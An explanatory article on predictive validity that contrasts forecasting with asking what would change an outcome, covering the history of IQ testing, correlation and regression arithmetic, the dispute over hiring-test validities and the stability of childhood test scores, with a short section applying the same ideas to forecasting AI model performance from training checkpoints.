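# Forecasting later performance from early test scores: correlations and experimental checks

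## Two questions about an early test score

People often use an early test score to forecast a later result. Schools test children early in their education and expect the low scorers to do worse years later. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test a model partway through its training to estimate how good the finished model will be. Psychologists call the extent to which an early score forecasts a later result its *predictive validity*, and they usually express it as a correlation. People have disagreed about what can be concluded from such a correlation for most of the history of mental testing.

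Suppose a four-year-old girl scores near the bottom of her age group on an ability test. Someone, perhaps a parent or a school psychologist, has to decide what to expect of her at twelve and whether to do anything about it. The forecast question is whether she will rank low at twelve if she stays in the same home and attends the usual schools. The change question is whether she would still score low at twelve if her schooling or home changed.

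The two questions can have different answers. Suppose the girl hears little of the language of the test at home. If nothing changes, she may well still be behind at twelve, and a pessimistic forecast would be correct. But if she spends the next two years in a nursery where adults talk to her in that language all day, she may catch up. The forecast applies only if nothing changes, so it gives her parents no reason to turn the nursery down. A correlation between scores at four and scores at twelve helps answer the forecast question, but answering the change question requires an experiment or something close to one.

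### Basic terms

The girl's score at four is the *predictor*, the early score used to make a forecast. Her result at twelve, say on a reading test, is the *criterion*, the later result being forecast.

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. If researchers test 500 children at four and again at twelve, and most of those who score above average at four also score above average at twelve, the correlation is positive. At +1, the later scores lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against the early ones. At 0, there is no straight-line relation, and below 0, high early scores tend to go with low later ones. A simple formula uses the correlation to forecast one child's later score, with a margin of error.

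*Rank-order stability* is how far individuals keep their order in a group between two measurements. If Ana knows more words than Ben at four, Ben knows more than Carla, and the same holds at twelve, their order is perfectly stable. *Mean-level change* is a rise or fall in the group's average score, as when all three children know thousands more words at twelve than at four. A correlation reflects the children's relative positions and is not affected by mean-level change. If a new reading scheme added exactly ten points to every child's score at twelve, the correlation with the scores at four would stay the same.

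A *confounder* is a cause of both the early and the later score that makes the early score look more influential than it is. Poverty is an obvious candidate, since it may lower a child's score at four and then, through worse schools, lower it again at twelve. The two scores would correlate even if the child's skills at four had no effect on her later skills. The early score would still predict the later one for as long as the poverty lasted, but coaching her on the tested skills might raise the early score without raising the later one.

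*Random assignment* means letting chance decide who gets the changed conditions. A researcher might toss a coin for each of 200 low-scoring four-year-olds, sending those who get heads to a new nursery and leaving the rest with whatever their families had already arranged. Any differences between the two groups at the start, whether in poverty or in causes nobody thought to record, are then due to chance. If the groups' average scores at age twelve differ by more than chance would explain, the nursery is the likely reason.

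Such an experiment gives an average for the group. It cannot show what this particular girl would have scored in the other condition, because she experiences only one. It also tests only one change, so if a nursery made no difference, that would be poor evidence that a different nursery, or a move to another school at seven, would make none either.

### From Binet to Cronbach

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who devised the forerunner of modern IQ tests, explicitly refused to use it to make forecasts. In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed Binet, a psychologist, to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up. The commission wanted special classes and needed a way to identify the children who belonged in them (Minton, 1998, *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level*). Binet and Simon, a young physician, tried out short tasks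 on children between two and twelve from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums. They kept thirty that separated slow learners from the rest. The easiest task was following a lighted match with the eyes, and the hardest was explaining how abstract words such as boredom and weariness differ.

In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) limited the examiner to assessing the child's condition at the time of the test. He offered no prognosis and left open whether a child's retardation, as it was then called, could be cured or even improved. He believed that the scale picked out natural intelligence and disregarded schooling. But he also wrote that it ranked children rather than measuring intelligence as one measures length, and he thought a ranking was enough for practical purposes. A ranking is nearly enough for deciding which class a child should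 join this year, but that decision assumes that the special class will help the child more than the ordinary one. Whether it will is a change question, which a ranking of children cannot settle.

Binet and Simon's 1908 revision arranged the tasks by age, placing a task at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who performed like an average eight-year-old now had a "mental level" of eight. American testers translated this as "mental age", and Minton argues that the new phrase implied an ordered developmental progression that Binet had not intended. The phrase probably encouraged forecasting, because if development follows such a progression, a child who is two years behind seems likely to stay behind.

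In 1909 Binet attacked the view that a person's intelligence is a fixed quantity as "brutal pessimism", in a line that a Macmillan psychology textbook reprints. In a passage from the same year, which appears in The Hechinger Report's *Even the father of IQ tests thought the results weren't written in stone*, he complained more specifically that teachers lose interest in pupils of low intelligence. This is a problem for anyone who relies on correlations, because if teachers do less for the children they expect to fail, a low score helps cause the later failure and makes the test look more accurate.

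The English psychologist Cyril Burt took close to the opposite view. In *How the Mind Works*, a collection of BBC radio talks that Chitty's *Differing Views of Human Intelligence* (2011) dates to 1933, Burt defined intelligence as inborn, all-round intellectual ability, "not due to teaching or training", and said psychologists could measure it accurately and easily. In a 1950 broadcast he described an ideal community that would discover each child's natural ration of intelligence, provide a suitable education, and then guide the child into a matching career. Anyone who accepts this view has already answered the change question without an experiment. The view mattered in practice in England, where an examination at ten or eleven determined which kind of secondary school children attended and where, Chitty writes, streaming in primary schools often decided a child's educational future at seven.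 By 1957 a working party of the British Psychological Society had conceded that many pupils could raise their IQ scores over time and that environment must have some effect.

The American psychologist J. McVicker Hunt made the broader challenge in *Intelligence and Experience* (1961). He argued that intelligence consists of strategies for processing information, which children develop as they deal with their surroundings. Hunt (1969) recalls in *Has Compensatory Education Failed?* that he had called the ideas he opposed "fixed intelligence" and "predetermined development".

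Burt (1969), in *Intelligence and Heredity*, answered that Hunt had confused two meanings of "intelligence". If it means a genetic characteristic of the fertilized egg, its amount is fixed by definition, just as a £100 legacy remains a £100 legacy whether the heir invests or squanders it. If it means a tested IQ, no competent psychologist had ever thought it absolutely fixed, and the finding that it stays roughly constant came from retesting large groups of children.

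The distinction is a good one, but it helps Burt less than he supposed. The girl's parents can see her test score but not the legacy. The rough constancy of scores was found in children who mostly went on living as they had before, so it answers the forecast question. Burt seems to have seen that he needed more than retests, because he also appealed to identical twins who had grown up in different homes. That is the right kind of comparison for testing whether surroundings matter. But Burt's official biographer, Leslie Hearnshaw, concluded that he eventually fabricated data to support his theory of inheritance, as Chitty reports, so his figures can't be used as evidence.

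Hunt's 1969 article was a reply to another psychologist, Arthur Jensen, and the two men interpreted the same correlation differently. Jensen reported that IQ at four or five correlates about 0.70 with IQ at seventeen, so early scores predict roughly half of the variance (a measure of how widely people's scores differ) in the later ones. Hunt did not dispute the number, but he took Jensen to regard intellectual growth as largely predetermined. He proposed that about half of mental development has typically taken place by the age of four, which would make early experience especially important. Neither reading follows from the correlation, which describes differences between children rather than how much of a child's growth is complete, and which is compatible with either large or small effects of early experience. Jensen accepted that his estimate of how far genes account for differences in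 IQ held only for the population studied and could change if conditions did, so on this point the two men were closer than their conclusions suggest.

Lee Cronbach had already explained why disputes like this one tended to stay unresolved. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, an address to the American Psychological Association, Cronbach (1957) described a field split between experimenters and what he called correlators. Experimenters change conditions and compare the average results, so they treat differences between individuals as a nuisance and call them "error variance". Correlators study the differences that already exist between people. They want everyone in the sample to have had the same treatment, because differences in treatment make their predictions less accurate. Each group therefore discarded as noise what the other was studying. The division also showed in psychologists'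 opinions of historical figures. In one survey, esteem for the experimenters correlated −0.80 with esteem for those who used correlational methods.

Cronbach concluded that a predictor can be valid and still be useless for a decision, which bears directly on the girl of four. Suppose a school can offer two reading programmes, and the test at four forecasts reading at twelve equally well under both. If all children, whatever their score, would read better after programme A, the school should put everyone in A and does not need the test. The test is useful for this choice only if it helps identify the children who would do better in B. Psychologists call this an aptitude-treatment interaction, meaning that the benefit of a treatment depends on a characteristic of the person who receives it.

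One of Cronbach's examples came from a study by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Some children watched a sound film about a small boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, while matched groups of the same age read the words of the soundtrack. Average comprehension was almost the same either way, but a general mental test correlated only 0.30 with what children learned from the text, compared with an average of 0.77 for the film. Cronbach couldn't explain the gap and wanted to see such findings replicated, and the study covered a single story rather than eight years of growing up. If the result is sound, though, the same test predicted learning weakly under one way of teaching and strongly under another. It would then make little sense to give a test a single predictive validity without saying what happens to the children between the test and the later result.

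Cronbach wanted the two camps to merge and study people and treatments together. In *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1975), he described that hybrid discipline as flourishing.

### The same questions for an AI model

The forecast question and the change question also apply to AI language models. A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In *pre-training*, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, throughout this process. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through pre-training is the closest equivalent to a four-year-old child.

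Pre-training produces a *base model*, which continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. It may answer a question with more questions. *Post-training* is the further training that usually turns a base model into a product. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of the answers they want, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

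A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as 500 mathematics problems with known solutions. Developers run it using a *harness*, the software that sets the model's tools, memory and prompts during the test. One harness might give the model a calculator and several attempts at each problem, while another allows a single attempt and no tools. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

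Suppose a developer has taken six models a tenth of the way through pre-training, and one does badly on the mathematics benchmark. Computing time is expensive, so the developer must decide whether to drop that model. The forecast question is whether it will still rank low if all six finish training as planned. The change question is whether it would still score low if the developer altered the remaining training text, the post-training or the harness.

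The same terms apply to models with little adjustment. The benchmark score at the checkpoint is the predictor, and the finished model's score is the criterion. If all six candidates improve with further training, that is mean-level change. If the weakest candidate at the checkpoint is still the weakest at the end, that part of the ranking has stayed the same. Confounders are a particular worry when comparing models from different companies. A rich company can afford better pre-training text and better post-training, so its models may score well both early and late without the early score affecting the later one.

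A model's case differs from the child's in two ways. First, a new harness can raise a score without changing the model, so "would it still score low if something changed?" covers changes to the test as well as changes to the model. Second, a developer can copy a checkpoint exactly, train one copy as planned and the other differently, and compare the results, which nobody can do with a child. The comparison is imperfect because training involves chance, and two copies trained on the same plan can end up somewhat different. It is also expensive at full scale, which gives developers a strong reason to rely on correlations across the models they already have.

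## Turning a correlation into a forecast

### Running the study

A *predictive validity study* follows the same people from the early test to the later result. To find out how well an ability test at age four forecasts reading at twelve, researchers first test a sample of the kind of children they will later make forecasts about, say 500 four-year-olds from ordinary nurseries. They keep the scores from anyone who will teach the children or judge their reading. Eight years later they trace the children, give them a reading test and correlate the two sets of scores.

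To calculate the correlation, the researchers convert every score into a number of *standard deviations* (SDs), the usual measure of spread, above or below the group's average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. The researchers then multiply each child's two numbers together. The product is positive if the child was on the same side of the average both times, and negative if the child crossed it. The average of the 500 products is the correlation, r, which psychologists call a *validity coefficient* when it links a predictor to a criterion. Its value depends partly on which children happened to be chosen. If r is .50, the value in the wider population probably lies between about .43 and .56. With only 50 children, the range would be .26 to .68.

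Locking the scores away keeps them from influencing the criterion. Suppose the researchers ask teachers to rate each child's reading instead of giving a reading test, and the teachers know the scores from age four. A teacher who is unsure about a child may rely on the old score. If the early score correlates .40 with actual reading, and teachers give it half as much weight in their ratings as the reading itself, the correlation between score and rating rises to about .70. Psychologists call such a criterion *contaminated*. Teachers may also treat children differently because of their scores. Neglecting the low scorers, which was Binet's complaint, raises the correlation, and giving them extra lessons lowers it.

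Eight years is a long wait, so researchers often measure the predictor and the criterion at the same time. For example, an employer tests its current employees and correlates their scores with their supervisors' current ratings. This correlation is called *concurrent validity*. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the vast majority of research on hiring tests uses this design. In one review of work sample tests, which ask candidates to perform a piece of the job, 98% of the studies used it.

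A concurrent study is a weaker substitute because it leaves out the time between the early test and the later performance. If all 500 children took both tests at twelve, the correlation would show how closely ability and reading are related at that age, but not which children change rank between four and twelve. Concurrent studies of employees also omit applicants the company rejected and people who left, and those who stayed may have learned some of what the test measures while working there.

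The substitution may do little harm with adults. Some studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of ability tests from the US Employment Service, tested people who had just been hired, while others tested established employees. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) note in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that the two kinds of study gave similar validities. But adults in a job probably change rank less than children do between the ages of four and twelve, so the finding gives little support for making the same substitution with children.

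### A forecast for one child

Once researchers have r, they can turn an early score into a forecast. The *regression forecast* is the point on the straight line that best fits the two sets of scores:

forecast = average later score + r × (later SD ÷ early SD) × (early score − average early score)

If both tests have an average of 100 and an SD of 15, as IQ scales usually do, this reduces to 100 + r × (early score − 100). For a child who scores 120 at four, the forecast is 100 + .50 × 20, or 110, if r = .50, and 115.2 if r = .76. Jensen reported a slightly lower correlation, .70, for a longer interval.

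Children who score 120 at four will not all score the same at twelve. The *standard error of estimate* is the SD of their later scores around the forecast. It equals s × √(1 − r²), where s is the SD of the later scores in the whole group. If s is 15, the standard error is 15 × √.75, or 13.0, for r = .50, and 9.7 for r = .76.

| Correlation | Forecast for a child who scores 120 | Standard error | Range for about two-thirds of such children |
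|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15.0 | 85 to 115 |
| .50 | 110 | 13.0 | 97 to 123 |
| .76 | 115.2 | 9.7 | 105 to 125 |
| 1 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Without the early score, the forecast for every child would be 100, with a standard error of 15. An early score that correlates .50 with the later one reduces that error by only 13%, and about 22% of children who score 120 at four will still be below average at twelve. If the correlation is .76, that share falls to about 6%, but the standard error is still nearly two-thirds of what it would be without the early score. The correlation has to reach .87 to halve the standard error.

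These figures are right only if the relation between the two scores is a straight line and the later scores scatter equally widely at every level of the early score. A test may forecast well among low scorers and badly among high scorers, in which case a single standard error overstates the uncertainty for the low scorers and understates it for the high scorers. The figures also apply only to a child who resembles the children in the study and grows up in similar conditions.

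### Regression to the mean

The forecast for the child who scores 120 is closer to the average than her score at four. This is *regression to the mean*, and it happens whenever the correlation is below 1. Some children who score 120 at four guessed well on the day, some merely developed early, and some had a good nursery but went on to a poor school. Few of these advantages last for eight years, so as a group the children remain above average, but by less. With r = .50 they keep half of their 20-point lead, and with r = .76 they keep about three-quarters.

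Forecasts fall closer to the mean because the correlation is imperfect, not because a force pulls children towards the middle. The same calculation works backwards. If r = .50, children who score 120 at twelve had an average score of 110 at four. The spread of scores in the whole group also stays the same. When r = .50, the forecasts have an SD of only 7.5, but the actual scores scatter around them with an SD of 13.0, which gives the original SD of 15 (7.5² + 13.0² ≈ 15²). Some children leave the top of the distribution, and others who scored lower at four replace them.

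Regression to the mean can make a useless programme look effective. Suppose a charity selects four-year-olds who score 70, gives them a course of lessons, and tests them again later. With r = .50 between the two tests, the forecast for these children is 85 even if the lessons teach them nothing. If the charity compares only the scores before and after, it will report a gain of 15 points. It needs to assign the lessons at random among the low scorers, because those who get no lessons will show the same regression.

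### Correcting for measurement error

Measurement error also affects r itself. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that is not measurement error. A reliability of .80 means that 20% of the variance comes from such things as lucky guesses, tiredness or a distracting room. Random error of this kind weakens the correlation between two tests, and a formula from Charles Spearman (1904) estimates what the correlation would be without it:

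corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of predictor × reliability of criterion)

If the observed correlation is .45 and the reliabilities are .80 and .90, the corrected value is .45 ÷ √.72, or .53.

The formula depends on the errors being random and unrelated to each other. If the same lenient examiner tests a child on both occasions, the leniency raises both scores, and the observed correlation is too high even before correction. Contamination causes a similar problem when teachers all rely on the same old score. Their ratings will agree closely and so look reliable, and the formula does not remove this bias.

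The reliability estimate must also include the right kinds of error. Comparing the two halves of a test taken in a single morning misses the effect of a bad morning. For job ratings, psychologists usually rely on how closely two supervisors agree. Sackett and colleagues describe two average values in common use, .52 and .60. Dividing a validity coefficient by the square root of .52 raises it by 39%, while using .60 raises it by 29%, so two researchers with identical data can publish noticeably different results.

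Which correlation to use depends on the question. A theorist may be interested in the .53, which describes how closely the underlying abilities are related. A parent has only the child's actual score, which contains error, and so cannot forecast that accurately. For practical decisions, psychologists therefore often correct only for error in the criterion. This gives .45 ÷ √.90, or .47, which describes how well the actual test score forecasts the child's true reading level. The uncorrected .45 is the right figure for forecasting her score on an actual reading test.

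### Correcting for a narrowed range

Suppose a secondary school admits only children who do well on an entrance test and later correlates test scores with examination results. It has examination results only for the pupils it admitted, whose test scores vary less than those of all the candidates. This is *range restriction*, and it usually lowers the correlation. Comparing only AI models of similar size can have the same effect.

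Say the correlation among the admitted pupils is .30, and the SD of test scores among all candidates is 1.5 times the SD among those admitted. This ratio, U, is about what results from admitting the top 60% or so. To estimate the correlation for all candidates, measure examination results in units that make their SD among admitted pupils equal to 1. The part of the results that the test predicts then has an SD of .30, and the remaining scatter has a variance of 1 − .30², or .91. Widening the test scores by a factor of 1.5 widens the predicted part to .45 and leaves the scatter as it was. The total variance becomes .45² + .91, or 1.1125, so the SD is 1.055 and the correlation is .45 ÷ 1.055, or .43. As a formula:

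corrected r = rU ÷ √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

The calculation applies the line fitted to admitted pupils to the children who were rejected. It is correct only if the rejected children would have followed the same line with the same scatter, and the school cannot check this because it has no examination results for them. The calculation also assumes *direct* restriction, meaning that the school chose pupils by this test alone. If an interview decided who got in, the restriction on test scores is *indirect*, and its size depends on how closely interview ratings correlate with test scores.

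### The dispute over hiring tests

A continuing argument about hiring tests centres on the difference between direct and indirect restriction. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of research on predicting job performance, which psychologists cited for decades. It put the validity of cognitive ability tests at .51. That figure came from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, and it included large corrections.

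Sackett and colleagues argued that the range corrections behind this figure and many others were too large. Calculating U requires the SD of test scores among everyone who applied for the job, which studies of current employees cannot supply. Meta-analysts commonly took U from the few studies that had it and applied it to all the rest. One analysis of 120 European validity studies had estimates of U for 20 of them, averaging 1.61. Correcting for both criterion error and range restriction raised the average validity from .29 to .62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees. Correcting for criterion error alone would have given .40.

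In a study of current employees, the company must have hired people on some basis other than the test being studied, so any range restriction is indirect. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the SD of test scores falls to 60% of its original value, a U of 1.67. If the employer instead hires the top 30% on an interview that correlates .50 with the test, the SD falls only to 90%. The highest correlation they could find between two different kinds of selection method was .50.

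Hunter's (1983) analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, the source of the .51, had no applicant data. He pooled the scores of employees from many jobs and treated their spread as that of an applicant pool. This gave a U of 1.5, which Sackett and colleagues thought plausible only if nearly every employer had already hired on a very similar ability test and rejected most applicants. A later set of 264 studies with the same procedures gave a U of 1.06. Where Sackett and colleagues had no trustworthy U, they made no range correction, because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate. Their revised validity for cognitive ability tests was .31. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, ranked highest at .42.

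Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected to leaving studies of current employees uncorrected for range restriction. According to Sackett and colleagues, they accepted that restriction differs between studies of applicants and studies of current employees but thought that large restriction among current employees was more likely. Other critics pointed out that the two kinds of study had produced similar validities, which suggests similar restriction in both. Sackett and colleagues replied that in many of the applicant studies, employers had not used the test for hiring. A 1984 meta-analysis by Neal Schmitt and others separated the designs. The average validity of ability tests was .34 among current employees, .30 among applicants when the employer did not use the test to hire, and .26 when it did. This order would be expected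 if using the test narrows the range of scores, although the studies covered different jobs and the gaps are not large.

Hunter, Schmidt and Le had argued for larger corrections in 2006, reporting that most restriction is indirect and that the direct formula corrects too little for it. When an employer selects people on something other than the test, the spread of their true ability narrows, but the spread of measurement error in their test scores does not. The ratio of observed SDs therefore understates how far true ability has narrowed. They estimated that earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between mental ability and job performance about 25% too low. Sackett and colleagues accept this mechanism, but it magnifies whatever restriction is present, so it produces a large correction only if U was large to begin with. The two sides disagree about how large U is.

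Newer evidence on U mostly supports Sackett and colleagues. Their reply to the commentaries cites a 2019 reanalysis of the technical reports behind Hunter's data, which found less restriction than he had. After an adjustment for using pooled employees, the SD within a typical job was 86% of the applicant SD, a U of about 1.16. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) found that using national norms instead of the spread in recent local applicant pools also inflates the figures.

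Making no correction in effect assumes a U of 1, which is too low if U is 1.16. Sackett and colleagues estimated .32 for Hunter's set of studies. Putting a U of 1.16 into the direct formula would raise that to about .37, so their figure may be slightly low, but .51 looks much too high. The argument continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes several of the earlier critics, defends the tests' continued use in hiring and admissions. Sackett and colleagues do not want to abandon the tests either. They say their estimates concern supervisors' ratings of overall performance, and ability may forecast success in training better than it forecasts those ratings.

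### Floors and ceilings

Sometimes the scores bunch together because the test is too easy or too hard. If a reading test for twelve-year-olds contains only simple words, many children will get everything right, and their scores won't separate the good readers from the excellent ones. This is called a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* occurs when a test has no items easy enough for the weakest children, so they all score near zero. Binet and Simon avoided this by starting their scale with a very easy task, following a lighted match with the eyes.

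Bunching usually lowers the correlation, but moderate bunching has a fairly small effect. Suppose that, without bunching, scores on an early test would follow a bell curve and have a correlation of .50 with later reading. If the test is so easy that the top half of the children all get full marks, the correlation falls only to .43. If it is so hard that four-fifths of the children get the minimum score, the correlation falls to about .33.

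The forecasts for the bunched children lose more accuracy. In the easy test, a child who would have scored 130 on a better test gets the same full marks as one who would have scored 101. The best forecast for both is 106, the average later score of everyone at the ceiling, whereas a better test would have forecast 115 for the first and about 100 for the second. The correction for range restriction does not help, because no children are missing from the sample. The test did not measure the differences among the bunched children, and only a test with harder or easier items would. A ceiling on the later test causes a different error. Children who started near the top have no room to show improvement, so a programme that helped them may appear to have had no effect.

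### Cut-offs and base rates

Schools and employers often need a yes-or-no decision rather than a forecast in points, so they set a *cut-off*, a score that separates the people they will act on from the rest. How often they are wrong depends on r, the cut-off, and the *base rate*, which is the share of people who would succeed (or fail) anyway.

In *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (1939), H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell of the Western Electric Company published tables that combine a test's validity coefficient, the percentage of present employees who are satisfactory, and the percentage of applicants hired. They were responding to colleagues who had become pessimistic about validity coefficients between .20 and .50. Efficiency was usually measured by the percentage reduction in the standard error, which was only 13% for a test with r = .50.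 Taylor and Russell asked instead how many good employees a company would get. Suppose half of its present employees are satisfactory and it hires the best 30% of applicants. Without the test, 50% of those hired would be satisfactory, and with a perfect test, 100% would be. A test with r = .50 gives 74%, or 84% if the company hires only the top tenth.

Both ways of judging the test are correct, because they measure different things. The standard error describes how far off one person's forecast is likely to be. An employer who hires hundreds of people can accept many individual mistakes as long as the average improves, and can improve it further by hiring a smaller share of applicants. A company that hires the top 20% using a test with r = .50 gets slightly better results than one that must hire 65% using a perfect test.

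A school looking for children who will struggle is choosing from the bottom of the distribution instead of the top, but the same tables apply when scores are bell-shaped. The figures below are approximate numbers for 1,000 children, converted from Taylor and Russell's tables for r = .50. A false alarm is a child the school flags who would have read adequately anyway.

| Children who will have reading difficulties | Children flagged | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Missed |
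|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 68 | 68 |
| 100 | 300 | 66 | 234 | 34 |
| 300 | 50 | 36 | 14 | 264 |
| 300 | 100 | 65 | 35 | 235 |
| 300 | 300 | 156 | 144 | 144 |

The correlation is the same in every row. Where 100 children in 1,000 will have difficulties, flagging the lowest 100 scorers produces about two false alarms for every correct flag and misses two-thirds of the children who need help. Flagging the lowest 300 finds two-thirds of those children but produces 234 false alarms. Where difficulties are three times as common, flagging the lowest 100 is correct about twice as often. A school that reads that a test worked elsewhere should therefore find out how common the difficulty was there.

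*Sensitivity* is the share of children with later difficulties whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of children without later difficulties whom it does not flag. In a population where 100 children will have difficulties, flagging 300 children instead of 100 raises sensitivity from 32% to 66% but lowers specificity from about 92% to 74%.

A better test reduces both kinds of error without removing them. With r = .75 and a base rate of 100 in 1,000, flagging the lowest 100 scorers would find 51 of the children who will have difficulties and miss 49. Even a perfect correlation would not prevent false alarms if the cut-off were too high for the base rate. A school that flagged 300 children when only 100 were going to struggle would find all 100 but also flag 200 others.

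## How well childhood test scores predict later ones

A forecast's accuracy depends mainly on the child's age at the first test and the number of years until the second. The worked examples above used correlations of .50 and .76. Either could be right for a school-age child, but both are far too high for a baby.

### Infancy

Nancy Bayley, a psychologist at the University of California, studied children's scores from birth to eighteen in *Consistency and Variability in the Growth of Intelligence* (1949). As Humphreys (1988) notes, some of her correlations between infant tests and school-age IQ were close to zero. Most other researchers, including Robert McCall and his colleagues in 1972, reported small positive correlations. One suggestion at the time was that children mature at different innate speeds, so a baby who is ahead may only be maturing early. Bayley thought the limitations of the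 tests made this hard to check.

IQ scores continued to change after infancy. McCall (1973) analysed the Fels Longitudinal Study, which tested middle-class children repeatedly. Their IQs changed by an average of 28.5 points between the ages of two and a half and seventeen, and one child in seven changed by more than 40 points. These figures probably describe the gap between each child's highest and lowest scores, because two unrelated IQ scores would differ by only about 17 points on average. This gap overstates how much a typical child's score changes between any two ages, because a child who takes many tests has many chances to score unusually high or low.

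The simplest explanation for why infant tests forecast so poorly is that they measure different abilities from later tests. A tester can only ask a six-month-old to do things like reach for a block or turn towards a bell, and reaching early may have little to do with reasoning well at age ten.

Humphreys suggested instead that tests from about twelve months onwards may already measure general intelligence, but that children's relative positions may change so quickly at that age that the scores soon go out of date. He concluded that the data could not rule this out. The two explanations are hard to separate using only an infant test and a school-age test, because both predict a low correlation. Tests a few months apart are more informative, because if relative positions are changing quickly, scores from tests close together should agree well and the agreement should fade as the gap grows.

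Rapid early growth could produce this reshuffling. *New method for representing mental growth* treats each score as the child's previous level plus the gain since then. In infancy the gains are large compared with the starting level, while between fifteen and adulthood the average gain is only half an SD. If babies differ more in how much they gain than in where they began, their ranking at two will mostly reflect the gains. Fifteen-year-olds have little growth left, so their ranking stays mostly the same into adulthood.

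Infant scores also contain a lot of measurement error. Babies get tired, hungry or distracted, and testers often have to infer what a baby knows from where it looks. As a group, the 74 infants in *Stability in Infant Rule-Learning* did not reliably prefer patterns that broke a rule to patterns that followed it in either of two sessions. When a task produces no effect across the group, the differences between individual babies may be mostly noise.

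Some tests for babies predict later scores better than others. In a *habituation* test, the experimenter repeatedly shows a baby the same picture and times how quickly the baby loses interest. In a *recognition memory* test, the baby sees a familiar picture beside a new one, and looking longer at the new one suggests that the baby remembers the old one. Both tests depend on taking in and remembering information, as do later IQ tests.

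*A meta-analysis of infant habituation and recognition memory performance* (1993) pooled studies that gave babies these tests in their first year and measured their IQ between the ages of one and eight. The average correlation between test scores and later IQ was .36 when weighted by sample size, and the median was .45. This suggests that smaller studies tended to report higher correlations, which often happens when researchers publish mainly their promising results. For babies with no known medical or developmental risk, these tests predicted IQ better than standard infant tests did. But they were not consistently better predictors than the parents' education and social position.

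A correlation of .36 is too low to predict one baby's later score precisely. If a baby scores 20 points above average on an IQ-style scale, the forecast for the later score is 107, with a standard error of 14, compared with 15 without the test.

Gustavson, Borriello and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of general cognitive ability from infancy to adulthood*, used data on 1,098 twins from Colorado who took a range of tests at seven and nine months, then ability tests at ages one to two, three, seven, sixteen and about twenty-nine. Two of the infant measures predicted adult ability. Preference for new objects correlated .16 with it, and the tester's rating of how well the baby stayed on task correlated .18. The ability score from age one to two had a much higher correlation, .39. From age seven onwards, scores correlated between .72 and .86 with later ones, according to Hedrih (2025) in *Cognitive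 ability becomes increasingly stable after age 3, study finds*.

CU Boulder's press release, *What does a baby's babbling tell you about future intelligence* (2025), gives a larger figure for the infant tests, reporting that they predicted about 13% of the variance in scores at age thirty, equivalent to a correlation of .36. The two best measures each account for only about 3% on their own, so the 13% presumably comes from combining all seven. A combination that fits one sample usually predicts less well in the next, because some of the fit is due to chance. Gustavson described the signal as modest and warned against concluding that cognition is fixed at seven months.

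Researchers who cannot wait for adult scores have to find a substitute. In *Infant Predictors of Preschool and Adult IQ*, psychologists tested 208 pairs of twins at seven, eight and nine months and used the average IQ of each pair's parents to judge which measures would forecast adult IQ. By that standard, vocalizations were among the successful predictors. In the Colorado follow-up, which had the twins' own adult scores, novelty preference and task orientation were the two measures that stood out.

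### From early childhood to adulthood

The largest body of evidence on children and adults comes from *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024), which combined 1,288 correlations from 205 longitudinal studies with 87,408 participants. Participants were aged 1 to 88 at the first test, and the time between tests ranged from a day to 79 years. Breit and colleagues excluded clinical samples and studies that gave every participant an intervention between the tests, so their results mostly describe how scores develop under ordinary conditions. Their search terms also excluded papers about infants, so there is little data on the youngest ages.

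For people first tested at twenty and retested five years later, the average correlation across several kinds of ability was .76. The examples above use this figure, which applies to young adults, not four-year-olds. The correlation was highest for general intelligence, at .80. It was .79 for knowledge, such as vocabulary, .71 for solving unfamiliar problems, and .69 for working memory. Correcting for measurement error raised the overall average to .86, so even young adults' rankings on the underlying abilities change somewhat.

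Breit and colleagues fitted a curve to show how stability depends on age and interval. For general intelligence, their estimates give:

expected correlation = .716 − .003 × e^(−.258 × (age − 20)) + .095 × e^(−.138 × (interval − 5))

Here *e* is about 2.718, *age* is the age at the first test, and *interval* is the number of years until the second. The middle term lowers the correlation for children first tested young, by about .19 at age four, .07 at eight and almost nothing by eighteen. The last term shrinks as the interval grows, quickly at first and then more slowly, so lengthening the interval from one year to six lowers the correlation more than lengthening it from eleven to sixteen.

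The curve gives a correlation of about .6 between ability test scores at ages four and twelve. If a girl scores 80 at four, her forecast score at twelve is 88, with a standard error of 12. About one in six children with her score would be above average by then. A forecast of her reading would be less certain, because the first test did not measure reading.

The curve also gives a correlation of about .6 between scores at age four or five and scores at seventeen, for which Jensen reported .70. At .6, early scores account for a little over a third of the variance in later ones, compared with about half at .70. Rounding in the published coefficients could move the estimate by a few hundredths either way, but probably not as far as .70.

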